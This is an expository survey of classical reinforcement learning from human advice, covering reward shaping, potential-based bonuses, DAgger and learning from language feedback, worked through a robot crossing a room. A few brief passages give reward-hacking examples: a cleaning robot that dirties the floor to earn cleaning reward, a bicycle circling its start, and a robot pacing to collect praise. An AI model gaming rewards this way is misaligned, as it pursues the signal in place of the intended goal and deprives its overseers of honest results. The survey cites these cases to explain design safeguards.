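# Classical reinforcement learning from human advice, corrections and explanations

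## Scalar reward and the other things a teacher can tell a learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, which changes its environment, and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. Over many attempts, the agent shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings more reward. Because the reward is a scalar, meaning a single number, a low reward does not show the agent what it did wrong or what would have been better.

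A person watching the agent often knows both. Since the 1990s researchers have therefore built agents that also accept rules, praise for single actions, demonstrations, corrections and explanations. Before the field existed, Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to build a simple "child machine" and educate it, only partly through rewards and punishments. If the teacher has no other means of communication, he argued, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of a child who has to discover the text of a poem through a game of twenty questions, with a blow for every "no", and would be hit many times. Turing suggested adding "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language for orders, which he thought would greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed. Most of the later research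 addresses how large that reduction is and how much effort it requires from the teacher.

### A robot, a room and a rug

A robot must cross a room from S to the door, D, without touching the rug. The rug covers the two squares marked #, so the only safe way past it runs along the far wall, at the top of the plan.

```
.  .  .  .  .
S  .  #  .  D
.  .  #  .  .
```

The state is the square the robot stands on. In each state, the robot can choose among five actions: up, down, left, right, or stay put. Its policy is its rule for choosing, which may involve chance ("half the time up, half the time right"). The attempt ends when the robot reaches the door, which gives a reward of 1, or touches the rug, which gives 0. Every other step also gives 0.

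Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay. Take γ = 0.9. The shortest safe route has six moves, so the best policy earns 0.9⁵, about 0.59, from the start. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted reward the robot can expect from there under its current policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the same expectation if the robot first takes action a and only then goes back to its policy. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, write it as

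Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ Pr(s′|s,a) V(s′),

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads, averaged over the possible next states s′. The advantage compares an action with the policy's own average, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, read it as whether an action does better or worse than expected.

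Suppose the robot is on the middle-row square just left of the rug, where it goes up half the time and right, onto the rug, the other half. From every other square it heads straight for the far wall and round. Going up is worth 0.66 and going right is worth 0, so the state is worth 0.33 and the two actions have advantages of +0.33 and −0.33. Retreating one square to the left is worth 0.53, which gives it an advantage of +0.20. The retreat wastes a move, but it is still better than the robot's average action there. Once the robot has learned always to go up, the state is worth 0.66 and the same retreat has an advantage of −0.12. An advantage can therefore change sign as the robot improves, even though the room and the reward stay the same.

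### Why one number at the end teaches slowly

A robot that knows nothing has to start by acting at random. Of the 15,625 possible sequences of six moves, four reach the door safely, so random play walks a shortest route about once in 3,900 attempts. It will also blunder to the door by longer ways now and then. What it learns from all this depends on the algorithm. Q-learning, a standard one, keeps a table of action values and after every step adjusts one entry:

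Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)],

where r is the reward just received, α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. If every entry starts at zero, stepping on the rug changes nothing at all, because 0 is what the table already predicted. The first arrival at the door changes a single entry, the one for the last move. A second pass along the same route changes the entry before it, and only the sixth pass leaves any trace at the starting square.

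Other algorithms, such as REINFORCE, adjust all the actions of an attempt together, in proportion to the reward that followed. The reward affects earlier actions sooner this way, but the algorithm doesn't distinguish the actions that helped from those that didn't. If the robot moved back and forth in a corner before finding the gap by the wall, the algorithm reinforces those movements too, and this error averages out only over many more attempts.

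This is the credit assignment problem, which is to work out which earlier actions deserve the credit or blame for a result. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who described it in 1961. They illustrate it with a small decision problem in which the first action alone determines whether the reward will be 1 or 0, although other actions follow before the reward arrives. An agent that sees only the sequence of actions and the final number has to vary its actions and compare the rewards. Poole and Lee list such sparse reward as one reason agents can need millions of samples to learn Atari games that people find simple.

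### What a teacher can add

Someone in the room could shorten the learner's search in several ways. The table lists them and where each falls in Najar and Chetouani's proposed classification.

| Signal | In the room with the rug | Place in the classification | What the robot must still work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Before the first attempt: "left of the rug, go up to the far wall, then right" | General advice | Which sensor readings mean "rug"; what to do where the rule is silent |
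| Suggested action | Just before the rug: "go up" | Contextual advice: guidance | In which other squares the suggestion holds |
| Approval or disapproval | After the step onto the rug: "bad" | Contextual advice: evaluative feedback | Which of the other four actions was better |
| Correction | After the same step: "you should have gone up" | Contextual advice: corrective feedback | In which other squares the correction holds |
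| Demonstration | The teacher steers the robot round by joystick | A channel of its own, outside advice | What to do in squares off the demonstrated route |
| Explanation | "Bad, because that square is rug; the lamp next to it doesn't matter" | No branch of its own | Which action to take instead |

Najar and Chetouani first distinguish demonstration, where the teacher performs the task, from advice, where the teacher only communicates. General advice applies regardless of the current state and can be given before learning begins. Contextual advice depends on the state in which the teacher gives it, and is either guidance about the next action or feedback on the last one. In evaluative feedback the teacher grades the action, while in corrective feedback the teacher also supplies a better one. Ranking two recorded attempts is also evaluative feedback, and is the form now familiar from the training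 of language models.

Researchers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. Najar and Chetouani complain that earlier authors used "advice" for almost anything, including constraints, preferences, explanations and demonstrations, and that some used "feedback" to mean grading and others to mean correcting. Their own definition of "advice" is still very broad, since it includes praise. The narrower sense, a statement of what to do under given conditions, is more useful for comparing channels.

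Explanations fit their scheme badly. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) accommodates them better, using a framework based on 141 papers. The framework separates evaluating, instructing and describing, and distinguishes signals about an instance (this step, this attempt) from signals about a feature (rugs in general). In one example, a household robot's owner can say they dislike how it cleaned a table, tell it to use another cleaner, or inform it that wooden surfaces of this type always need a special cleaner, which also applies to tables the robot has never seen.

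That reach is the main attraction of rules and explanations. When a teacher says "go up" on one square, the robot cannot determine whether the reason was the rug, the column, or the lamp. A teacher who writes a rule names the relevant conditions, and so controls which other situations the lesson applies to. The drawback, as Najar and Chetouani point out, is that the teacher has to foresee situations and understand the robot's sensors and motors to write a rule, whereas anyone can call out "up" at the right moment.

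As a rough guide, a verdict of good or bad carries at most 1 bit of information, as much as one fair coin toss. Naming one of five actions carries at most log₂5, or about 2.3 bits. The rule in the table gives the action for all six squares to the left of the rug, and in a room with a hundred times as many squares, the same rule would give it for six hundred.

These are upper limits, and feedback conveys less in practice. If the robot already acts well nine times in ten, each verdict conveys only about half a bit on average, because the robot could usually have guessed it. Silence, however, can add information. Metz and colleagues note that when a teacher is free to speak up and does not, the learner may be able to take it as agreement.

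The options a person could have picked matter as well. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every signal as a choice from a set. In the version that *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) spells out, a rating is a choice from a range of numbers, a comparison is a choice between two trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions), and a demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories. Jeon and colleagues found demonstrations best early on, when the learner knew little about the goal, and comparisons better later for fine-tuning. In a small environment constructed in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), the ranking reverses depending on how reliably the person picks the better option. A count of bits is therefore a reason to expect savings from a richer channel, but it doesn't guarantee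 them.

### Four ways into the learner

Najar and Chetouani distinguish four places where an algorithm can use a teacher's signal: the reward, the value function, the policy and the decision. The same praise can help when used in one of these places and do harm in another.

Adding praise to the reward as a number, the obvious way to use it, can make going back and forth more rewarding than reaching the door. Suppose the teacher is pleased to see the robot head for the wall and gives it 0.2 for every step up. Walking to the door from the start now earns 0.2 plus 0.59, or 0.79. Stepping up and then down forever earns 0.2 on every second move, which adds up to 1.05 with γ = 0.9. A robot that maximises reward correctly will therefore never leave the left-hand wall. Najar and Chetouani call such loops "positive circuits" and consider them a hazard of any added reward, whatever its source.

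The problem arises because the learner accumulates praise as reward, when the teacher meant it as a judgement of one step. Some researchers therefore apply praise directly to the value function, where it raises or lowers the value of the action itself. Written rules can be added the same way: wherever a rule applies, the algorithm adds a constant to the value of the advised action. This removes the incentive to collect praise repeatedly, but it still combines different kinds of information. Because of discounting, Q also encodes the distance to the goal, and "well done" contains no information about that distance. Najar and Chetouani warn that contextual advice can cause convergence problems here as well.

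A teacher's signal applied to the policy changes the action probabilities directly. One method multiplies the robot's own probabilities by a set inferred from the teacher's feedback, then rescales the result. If the robot would go up with probability 0.2 and right with 0.8, while the feedback implies 0.9 and 0.1, the products are 0.18 and 0.08, which rescale to 69% for up and 31% for right. Two prominent methods also use feedback close to the choice of action. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) predicts a person's approval and picks the action with the highest prediction. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats the feedback as an advantage. Another interactive method, Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, has the same acronym.

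Last, a teacher can override the robot's decision. The robot goes up because someone told it to, but the override itself changes nothing inside it. The robot learns only from what happens next, so if the reward still comes at the door, the credit assignment problem remains, though the robot reaches the door more often.

Najar and Chetouani conclude that applying advice directly to the policy works best overall. Their evidence is three comparisons published between 2012 and 2015, which is weak support for a general ranking because all three concern evaluative feedback. They also suggest that most methods built for praise would work for instructions and vice versa, which few people had tried at the time.

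### Counting the cost

Papers in this field regularly claim "sample efficiency", which can mean at least three things. The agent may need few environment steps, little of the teacher's time, or few signals from the teacher to learn the task.

Counting environment steps leaves out the teacher's time. Suppose a robot needs 40,000 steps to learn a task alone, in a simulator that runs overnight unattended, but only 2,000 with a person judging every step. That is a twentyfold saving in steps, but at three seconds per judgment it takes 100 minutes of the person's attention. A written rule might count as one signal but take fifteen minutes to write. Saving steps matters more on a physical robot, because each step takes real time, wears the machine and may need a supervisor anyway.

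Recent robotics papers show the same tension. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) grants that human corrections greatly speed up learning on hardware, but describes a "human bottleneck" because the need for constant vigilance limits how long and how widely anyone can train this way. Liu et al. have a reason to stress this point, since they are introducing a system that does without the human. *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of human interventions as a measure of efficiency. Across ten real-world manipulation tasks, its method improved success rates by 24.9% over the best earlier systems and reduced the number of interventions by 9.3%.

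Counting signals can also be misleading. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats feedback volume as either a count or the time spent per query, and notes that binary ratings are quick to give but the learner needs more of them. *CueLearner* (2025) seeks a compromise in which the teacher picks from a few options that indicate how to improve an action, without having to know the best action. Some signals are harmful. *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists bad advice and the expense of hiring experts among the drawbacks of using people.

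Besides speed, a teacher might want controllability, which is how reliably the teacher can install a chosen behaviour, change it later, and leave other behaviour intact. In the room, that means getting the robot to go round by the far wall, getting it to switch to the near wall after someone moves the rug, and finding that it still docks at its charger as before. Poole and Lee make a related distinction between an agent's aptitude, which includes how fast it learns, and its alignment, which is whether it learns what the person intended. A robot can have high aptitude but poor alignment, like the cleaning robot in one of their examples, which dirties the floor on purpose to collect the reward for cleaning it again.

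Najar and Chetouani arrange the channels along a spectrum from exploration to control, which runs from learning from reward alone through evaluative feedback, corrective feedback, guidance and instructions to demonstration. They hold that more control requires more interaction. The order is sensible, but they justify it by the content of the signals, not by measurement. It also concerns control over the learning process, which is narrower than controllability. A teacher who has steered the robot past the rug fifty times has had a great deal of control, but if the rug then moves, those demonstrations may get in the way, whereas a teacher who had written a rule could change one line.

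### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical results can show how much a signal saves for every problem that meets certain assumptions, and only they can show that a saving is impossible. The assumptions usually include a teacher who answers correctly or makes mistakes in a regular way.

Some experiments use simulated teachers, which are programs that generate feedback from a known good policy. A researcher can set the teacher's error rate at 10% or 30% and repeat the run a thousand times to find out when a method fails. Researchers can count environment steps and feedback signals accurately in these experiments, but they can't measure how much time a human teacher would spend. A simulated teacher also uses a feedback channel exactly as its programmer intended, while a person may not.

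Najar and Chetouani report that when people could teach only through praise, they also used it to steer the agent's next action, which hurt learning. They also report that performance improved significantly once people had a separate channel for guidance. Researchers could have discovered this only through experiments with human teachers. The usual weakness of such experiments is their small scale, often with few participants and a simple task.

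Robot trials test whether a method works outside a simulator, with noisy sensors, delays and the resources each real step uses. Because each run is resource-intensive, these trials seldom cover enough tasks or teachers to rank one channel above another. User studies can measure how much time, effort and patience teaching takes, and whether people would choose a channel if they had an alternative. A single session cannot show whether they would still use it a month later.

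## Mathematical results on what richer signals can save

The robot that collected praise on the left-hand wall and never reached the door resembles a well-known earlier case. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

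Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a numerical example. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3, so a step forward and a step back together gain 1.

### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot create such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher in states closer to success. A move from s to s′ then earns

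F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road in Klassen's example, each move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but each move back now costs an extra 3. Going back and forth loses 2, which is the ordinary cost of two moves.

In the room with the rug, let Φ be 0.2 on the squares along the far wall and 0 everywhere else, including the door. With γ = 0.9, stepping up to the wall earns a bonus of 0.18, and stepping back down earns −0.2. The second bonus is discounted by 0.9, so the pair adds up to 0.18 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0. On the walk to the door, the robot gets +0.18 for the step up, −0.02 for each of the four moves along the wall and −0.2 for the last step down, and these also add up to 0 after discounting. Walking to the door is therefore worth 0.59 again, and pacing is worth 0.

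This works for any route, because each potential along the way enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus. After n steps the discounted bonuses add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

which depends only on where the robot started and where it is now. If the potential is 0 wherever an attempt ends, every complete route collects the same total, −Φ(s₀), and so does pacing forever. Each action value in a state therefore falls by the same amount:

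Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

On the far wall all five actions lose 0.2, so the best action stays the same. The identity holds for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonuses is also nearly optimal without them.

Ng and colleagues also proved that a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works can rely only on bonuses of this form, since any other kind changes the best policy in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later characterised the full set of reward changes that leave the best policies unchanged.

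None of this shows that the bonuses save time. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that in Q-learning the bonuses have the same effect as filling in the table of action values with Φ before training starts. Suppose the robot takes its first step up from S, with a learning rate of 0.5. A learner with the bonus starts at 0 and moves halfway towards 0.18, reaching 0.09. A learner without the bonus, whose table already holds 0.2 for the squares on the wall, moves halfway towards 0.9 × 0.2, also reaching 0.09. Given the same experience, the two learners continue to make identical updates, and under the usual rules for choosing actions they behave identically.

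How much a potential helps therefore depends on how good the guess behind it is. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the true value of each state, but if someone already knew those values, the agent would have little left to learn. A bad guess can do harm. Wiewiora warns that an agent whose starting values are too low may take exponentially long to find the goal for the first time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based with ordinary bonuses on a humanoid robot and found only marginal gains in learning speed, but the potential-based bonuses were much less sensitive to their size.

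### Advice about actions, and praise with a ceiling

A potential over states can express "the far wall is a good place to be" but not "go up here". In a second paper from 2003, *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan let the potential depend on the action as well:

F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The bonuses still cancel, but each learned value now falls by Φ(s,a), which differs from action to action. The agent has to add Φ(s,a) back when it chooses.

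Suppose a teacher puts 0.5 on "up" in the square just left of the rug, and nothing on the other actions. Going up is truly worth 0.66 and retreating to the left 0.53. The robot will learn values of 0.16 for going up and 0.53 for retreating, so it would retreat if it acted on those values alone. Adding the 0.5 back raises the value of going up to 0.66, so the robot goes up. Early in training, when the learned values are all near zero, the same 0.5 makes the robot try going up first. If the advice is wrong, enough experience overrides it.

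Potential-based bonuses do not change which policy is best under the original reward. This protects the task from a bad teacher, but it also takes away some of a good teacher's control. For example, a teacher cannot use these bonuses to make a longer route optimal, perhaps to keep the robot away from a sleeping cat, if the original reward favors a shorter one.

Papudesi and Huber (2003), in *Learning from Reinforcement and Advice Using Composite Reward Functions*, made a different trade. They turned advice into ordinary extra reward, which can change the preferred route, and capped it so that it could not pay the agent to go round in a loop. In the simplest case the only task reward is R at the goal, and the agent would collect γⁿR from the state that the praised step leads to. Stepping back in order to earn the praise r again is then unprofitable as long as

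r < (1 − γ²) γⁿ⁻¹ R.

After the step up from S, the robot has five moves left, so n is 4 and the cap is 0.19 × 0.729, or about 0.14. The robot paced because the praise of 0.2 was over the cap. The cap shrinks with distance from the door and is below 0.03 at twenty moves, so a teacher who praises every good step equally will exceed the cap when the robot is far enough away.

Papudesi and Huber tried this on a robot navigation task. One recommendation moved the agent off the shortest path and onto a route the adviser preferred. A second recommendation, to take the same step in reverse, sent it back to the shortest path without trapping it between the two places. The method has to estimate the cap from action values that the agent is still learning.

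People who give live praise satisfy neither set of conditions very well. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses that the classical guarantee covers a potential that stays fixed. Human feedback shifts during training. For example, if a teacher stops praising a step once the robot has mastered it, the praise does not match differences in a fixed potential. COACH starts from that observation, and its convergence result treats praise as an advantage.

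### Copying an expert, or asking one

Demonstrations avoid the problem of reward loops because the learner can imitate the expert without any reward. The simplest method is to record which action the expert took in each state and train a program to predict it. But the program learns only from states the expert visited, and once it is in control, its own actions determine which states it reaches. A single mistake may take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow.

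Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner records each state and the expert's action there.
2. The learner trains a policy to predict those actions.
3. That policy performs the task, mistakes included, and the learner records the states it reaches.
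4. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken.
5. The learner adds the new labels to all the earlier ones, retrains on the whole collection and goes back to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, the learner keeps the policy that did best in validation. In early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

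Suppose a task lasts T steps, with a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step, and a policy trained to copy an expert disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. The policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as εT². One factor of T arises because the policy has T chances to go wrong, and the other because a policy that has gone wrong may keep incurring penalties for the rest of the task.

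With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, so a policy that is right 99% of the time can still fail completely. This happens if its one mistake in a hundred always falls on the first step, leaving it lost from the start. Mistakes spread evenly over the task do less damage. With a 1% chance of getting irrecoverably lost at each step, the policy wastes about 37 of the 100 steps on average.

DAgger's bound replaces one factor of T with u, the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The excess cost is then at most about uεT. If u is 5, ε is 0.01 and T is 100, this bound is 5, compared with 100 for copying.

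The size of u depends on the task. A robot that wanders one square back loses two moves, but touching the rug ends the attempt, so no expert can undo that mistake. When a mistake can forfeit everything that remains, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears.

The comparison of 5 with 100 also assumes the same ε for both methods, which favors DAgger. For copying, ε is the error in states the expert visits, while for DAgger it is the error of the best available policy over all the states that the learner's successive policies reached. Those include unusual states, and a simple policy may not be able to fit them all. The proof also requires a training method whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues get this from a strongly convex loss, which a deep neural network does not generally have. If the learner records only a few runs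 per round, the guarantee needs on the order of u²T² rounds, which is 250,000 in the example, ignoring constants.

Results in practice were much better than that. Ross and colleagues had a person supply the steering for a kart in a racing game where the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. Copying the expert did not improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were all much alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15.

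In a Super Mario game, the copied policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so it never showed how to get free. DAgger's policies ran into the same obstacles during training, and the expert labeled the correct actions there. The gain was far smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner's previous guess is only a small part of its next input. DAgger got 85.5% of characters right, against 83.6% for the copied policy.

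### Feedback that locates the mistake

DAgger's expert supplies the right action every time, but teachers often offer less, such as a remark about what is wrong. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) worked out how much such remarks can save. In their setting, the agent chooses an action and receives a comment in words, but doesn't see the reward. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each a complete description of the problem.

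Their guarantee assumes that the true hypothesis is in the set and that the agent can work out from any hypothesis how much reward each action would earn. It also assumes that the agent has a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a comment is consistent with a hypothesis. Finally, it assumes that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits the comments better than the true one.

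Xu and colleagues measure difficulty with what they call the transfer eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest possible list of actions in which each action's reward was still in doubt when the action was added. A reward is in doubt if two hypotheses both fit the feedback on every action already listed, up to some tolerance, but disagree about that reward. If each comment settles the reward of many other actions, the dimension is small.

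Guessing a hidden ten-digit code illustrates the range of possible savings. The agent enters a code and gets a reward of 1 if all ten digits are right, and no reward otherwise. The middle column gives the growth rates that Xu and colleagues derived for a solution of L steps with S options per step.

| Teacher's answer to a wrong guess | Growth in the general case | Most guesses for the code |
|---|---|---|
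| "Wrong" | S^L | 10,000,000,000 |
| The first wrong position | S × L | 91 |
| Every wrong position | (not among their cases) | 10 |
| The first wrong position and its correct digit | L | 11 |
| The whole code | constant | 2 |

If the teacher names every wrong position in a ten-digit code, the agent can keep the correct digits and try a new one everywhere else, so it needs at most ten guesses. If the teacher says only "wrong", each guess rules out just one of ten billion codes. An eleventh digit would make that search ten times longer, but an agent told every wrong position would still need at most ten guesses. The gain from the richer feedback therefore grows exponentially with the length of the code.

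The gain depends on the reward as much as on the teacher's comments. If the reward were still a single number but counted the correct digits, the agent could change one position at a time and see whether the reward rose or fell. It would need at most 91 guesses, the same as when a teacher names the first wrong position. Language has an exponential advantage over reward when success requires many parts to be right together, the reward gives no credit for partial success, and the comments let the agent work out the parts separately. A designer who can write a reward with partial credit may get most of the benefit without a teacher.

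Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX (Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration), starts with a random action. After each comment, it discards the hypotheses that fit the feedback so far clearly worse than the best one does. If some action is optimal under every remaining hypothesis, it takes that action. Otherwise, it picks the hypothesis with the highest achievable reward and takes the best action under it. In the code example, it always enters a code that could still be right, so it finishes within ten guesses when the teacher names every wrong position.

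In general, the total reward that HELiX loses over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), multiplied by the square root of the dimension and a smaller factor that depends on the size of the hypothesis set. At that rate, halving the average loss per round takes sixteen times as many rounds. With a better-behaved verifier, the exponent falls to 1/2, and halving the average loss takes four times as many rounds.

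Xu and colleagues also proved that, by this measure, language feedback is no harder to learn from than reward if the verifier can tell apart any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. However, their dimension can overstate a problem's difficulty. If a teacher names the best action and the rewards are otherwise arbitrary, the dimension is infinite, yet HELiX solves the problem in one step. The theory also leaves out the delay that makes ordinary reinforcement learning hard. Each action gets its own comment and does not change the situation for the next, so the learner does not have to assign credit across a sequence of states.

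Xu and colleagues ran HELiX on the games Battleship and Minesweeper by having a large language model write the hypotheses and score the actions. This version collected more reward than the same model did when it reasoned and then chose one action at a time. The proof doesn't cover this version, since nothing guarantees that the hypotheses include the true one or that the model reads the comments correctly.

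### When the learner misreads the feedback

When an agent learns by elimination, a single misreading can make it rule out the right answer. Suppose the teacher reports that positions 3 and 7 are wrong, and the agent takes this as 3 and 8. It then rules out the correct digit in position 8, and with it the true code. If the agent misreads one report in twenty, it has only about a 60% chance of reading ten reports correctly.

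HELiX tolerates some inconsistency, so it can still work despite occasional random errors, but a systematic misreading violates its assumption that feedback is unbiased. If the teacher counts positions from the right and the agent counts from the left, an agent that enters 0000000000, then 1111111111 and so on will reconstruct the code backwards, and more reports of the same kind will only reinforce the error.

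Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, start from the problem that a learner can misread comments. Their algorithm, TRACE, looks for a set of requirements, such as "from the 1990s" and "a comedy" for a film recommendation. When a comment seems to name a requirement, TRACE tests it by making several recommendations that satisfy both the new requirement and those it has already accepted. If any reply contradicts these requirements, TRACE drops the new one, and otherwise it accepts it.

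Li and colleagues proved bounds on the number of proposals that two versions must test. The first can only detect contradictions and tries candidate requirements at random, so its number grows roughly with H, the number of candidates. The second also extracts the names of requirements from the comments, and its number grows with K/p, where K is the number of true requirements and p is the chance that an informative comment yields a true requirement that is still missing.

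Ignoring constants, that is 60 tests without names and 6 with them for 60 candidates, 3 true requirements and p = 0.5. With the constants included, the theorems' upper limits for 95% confidence are 288 tests without names and 945 with them, and the guarantee with names is better only above about 200 candidates. In Li and colleagues' experiments, names helped with far fewer candidates. In a version of Mastermind with 60 candidates and 3 requirements, TRACE tested 18 proposals on average with names and 51 without, and its success rate was 99% with names and 74% without.

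The theorem for the version with names assumes that every extracted name is correct, so only experiments can show the effect of misreading. On a film recommendation benchmark, Li and colleagues replaced half of the extracted requirements with false ones. TRACE then succeeded in 60% of 100 runs, down from 90% without the false requirements. The best method that accepted requirements immediately fell from 23% to 8%, losing about two thirds of its successes, while TRACE lost a third.

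TRACE still has to understand the teacher well enough to recognise a contradiction. When Li and colleagues replaced their rule-based contradiction detector with a language model, in the version without names, the share of runs that ever found an acceptable recommendation fell from 57% to 21%. The tests also take up the user's time. With one test per proposal, TRACE succeeded in 65% of runs after an average of 4.4 rounds of feedback. It reached 86% when it could make up to 60 recommendations, far more than most people would consider when choosing a film.

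### What the bounds leave out about teachers

DAgger's analysis treats the expert as a fixed rule that returns an action for any state, and it ignores the effort of answering. Twenty laps of the kart experiment require about 20,000 steering labels. At the game's rate of five labels a second, a person would need a little over an hour to provide them, mostly during drives where the learner has control and the person's joystick has no effect. The Mario experiment used a program as the expert and about 100,000 labels per method, which would take a person more than five hours at the same rate. A human expert may also answer differently when tired, or be unsure what to do in a situation they would never have got into themselves. DAgger would train on those answers just as it does on good ones.

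The quantities that determine how much a signal saves are also hard to know in advance. Xu and colleagues say that the transfer eluder dimension can't be estimated directly when the learner is a language model, and u depends on how well a particular expert recovers from a particular learner's mistakes.

Above all, the bounds count each signal as one unit, however hard it was to produce. Someone who can name the wrong digits of a code generally knows the code, and could save nine rounds by reading it out. Partial feedback is useful when people can recognise a fault more easily than they can supply the right answer, as when a passenger who cannot drive notices that the car is too close to the kerb. How often this happens, and how much easier it is to recognise the fault, depend on the people giving feedback, so theorems about the learner cannot establish either.

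## Experiments with written advice and simulated teachers

A rule can save an agent trials only if the agent has some way to take it in. McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1960) proposed a program called the Advice Taker, whose behaviour a person could improve just by making statements to it, with little knowledge of its inner workings. McCarthy believed that to learn something, a program "must first be capable of being told it". He also anticipated the problem of sparse reward, as he thought clear successes and failures were too rare on hard problems for a machine to depend on them.

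His example was someone sitting at a desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program stores facts as logical formulas, such as that the desk and the car are at home, and that a person can walk around a home and drive around a county. It deduces from 16 such premises that the person should walk to the car and drive to the airport.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who commented on McCarthy's talk, objected that one of the premises was false. McCarthy had assumed that if A is at B and B is at C, then A is at C. If "at" includes being close to, as a person is to a desk, a long enough chain would put everything close to everything else. A program that only deduces can't discover this error, because it never compares its conclusions with what happens. McCarthy left the problem of learning from experience for later.

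Reinforcement learning makes that comparison possible. It supplies the last of five steps for using advice that Frederick Hayes-Roth, Philip Klahr and David Mostow set out in 1981. In the version that Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, gives in a set of lecture notes, a robot that hears "keep off the rug" would have to do the following:

1. Receive the advice.
2. Convert it to an internal representation, such as avoid(rug).
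3. Put it into a usable form. "Rug" might become a dark red patch in the floor camera, and "keep off" a ban on moving towards one.
4. Combine the ban with what it has already learned about the route.
5. Judge whether the advice was any good.

### Rules inside a neural network

*Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1994) describes an agent that covers all five steps. A person watches it play a simple video game and can give it advice at any time in a small programming language. The National Science Foundation later gave the University of Wisconsin $276,300 for this line of work and described the aim as widening the narrow "information pipeline" between people and learning programs.

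McCarthy wanted to instruct his program mostly in declarative sentences, which describe a situation and leave the program to draw the conclusions. Maclin and Shavlik chose imperatives instead, so their agent doesn't need to reason about the advice, but the teacher has to work out the right action for each condition.

The agent uses Q-learning, with a neural network in place of the table of action values. The inputs describe the agent's surroundings, and each output estimates the value of one action. The hidden units between them each add up their weighted inputs and switch on if the sum is high enough. A compiler translates the teacher's rule into new hidden units and adds them to the network.

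Under one sample rule, the agent should move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. The compiler creates a unit that should switch on only when both conditions hold. Suppose each condition has a weight of 4 and the unit has a threshold of 6. One condition alone gives 4, which is below the threshold, while both together give 8. With the usual S-shaped response, the unit outputs 0.88 when both conditions hold and 0.12 when only one does. If the unit connects to the output for "move east" with a weight of 0.5, it raises the estimated value of moving east by 0.44 when both conditions hold.

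The move north has to come second, so the network needs to record that the plan has started. It gets extra inputs for its previous action and for the previous state of the rule's units. A second new unit switches on if the plan began one step ago and the agent has just moved east, which raises the value of moving north. Another sample rule tells a surrounded agent to push east and move east repeatedly until it can no longer push or is no longer surrounded. The compiler handles this loop in a similar way, adding units that track which half of the loop the agent is in.

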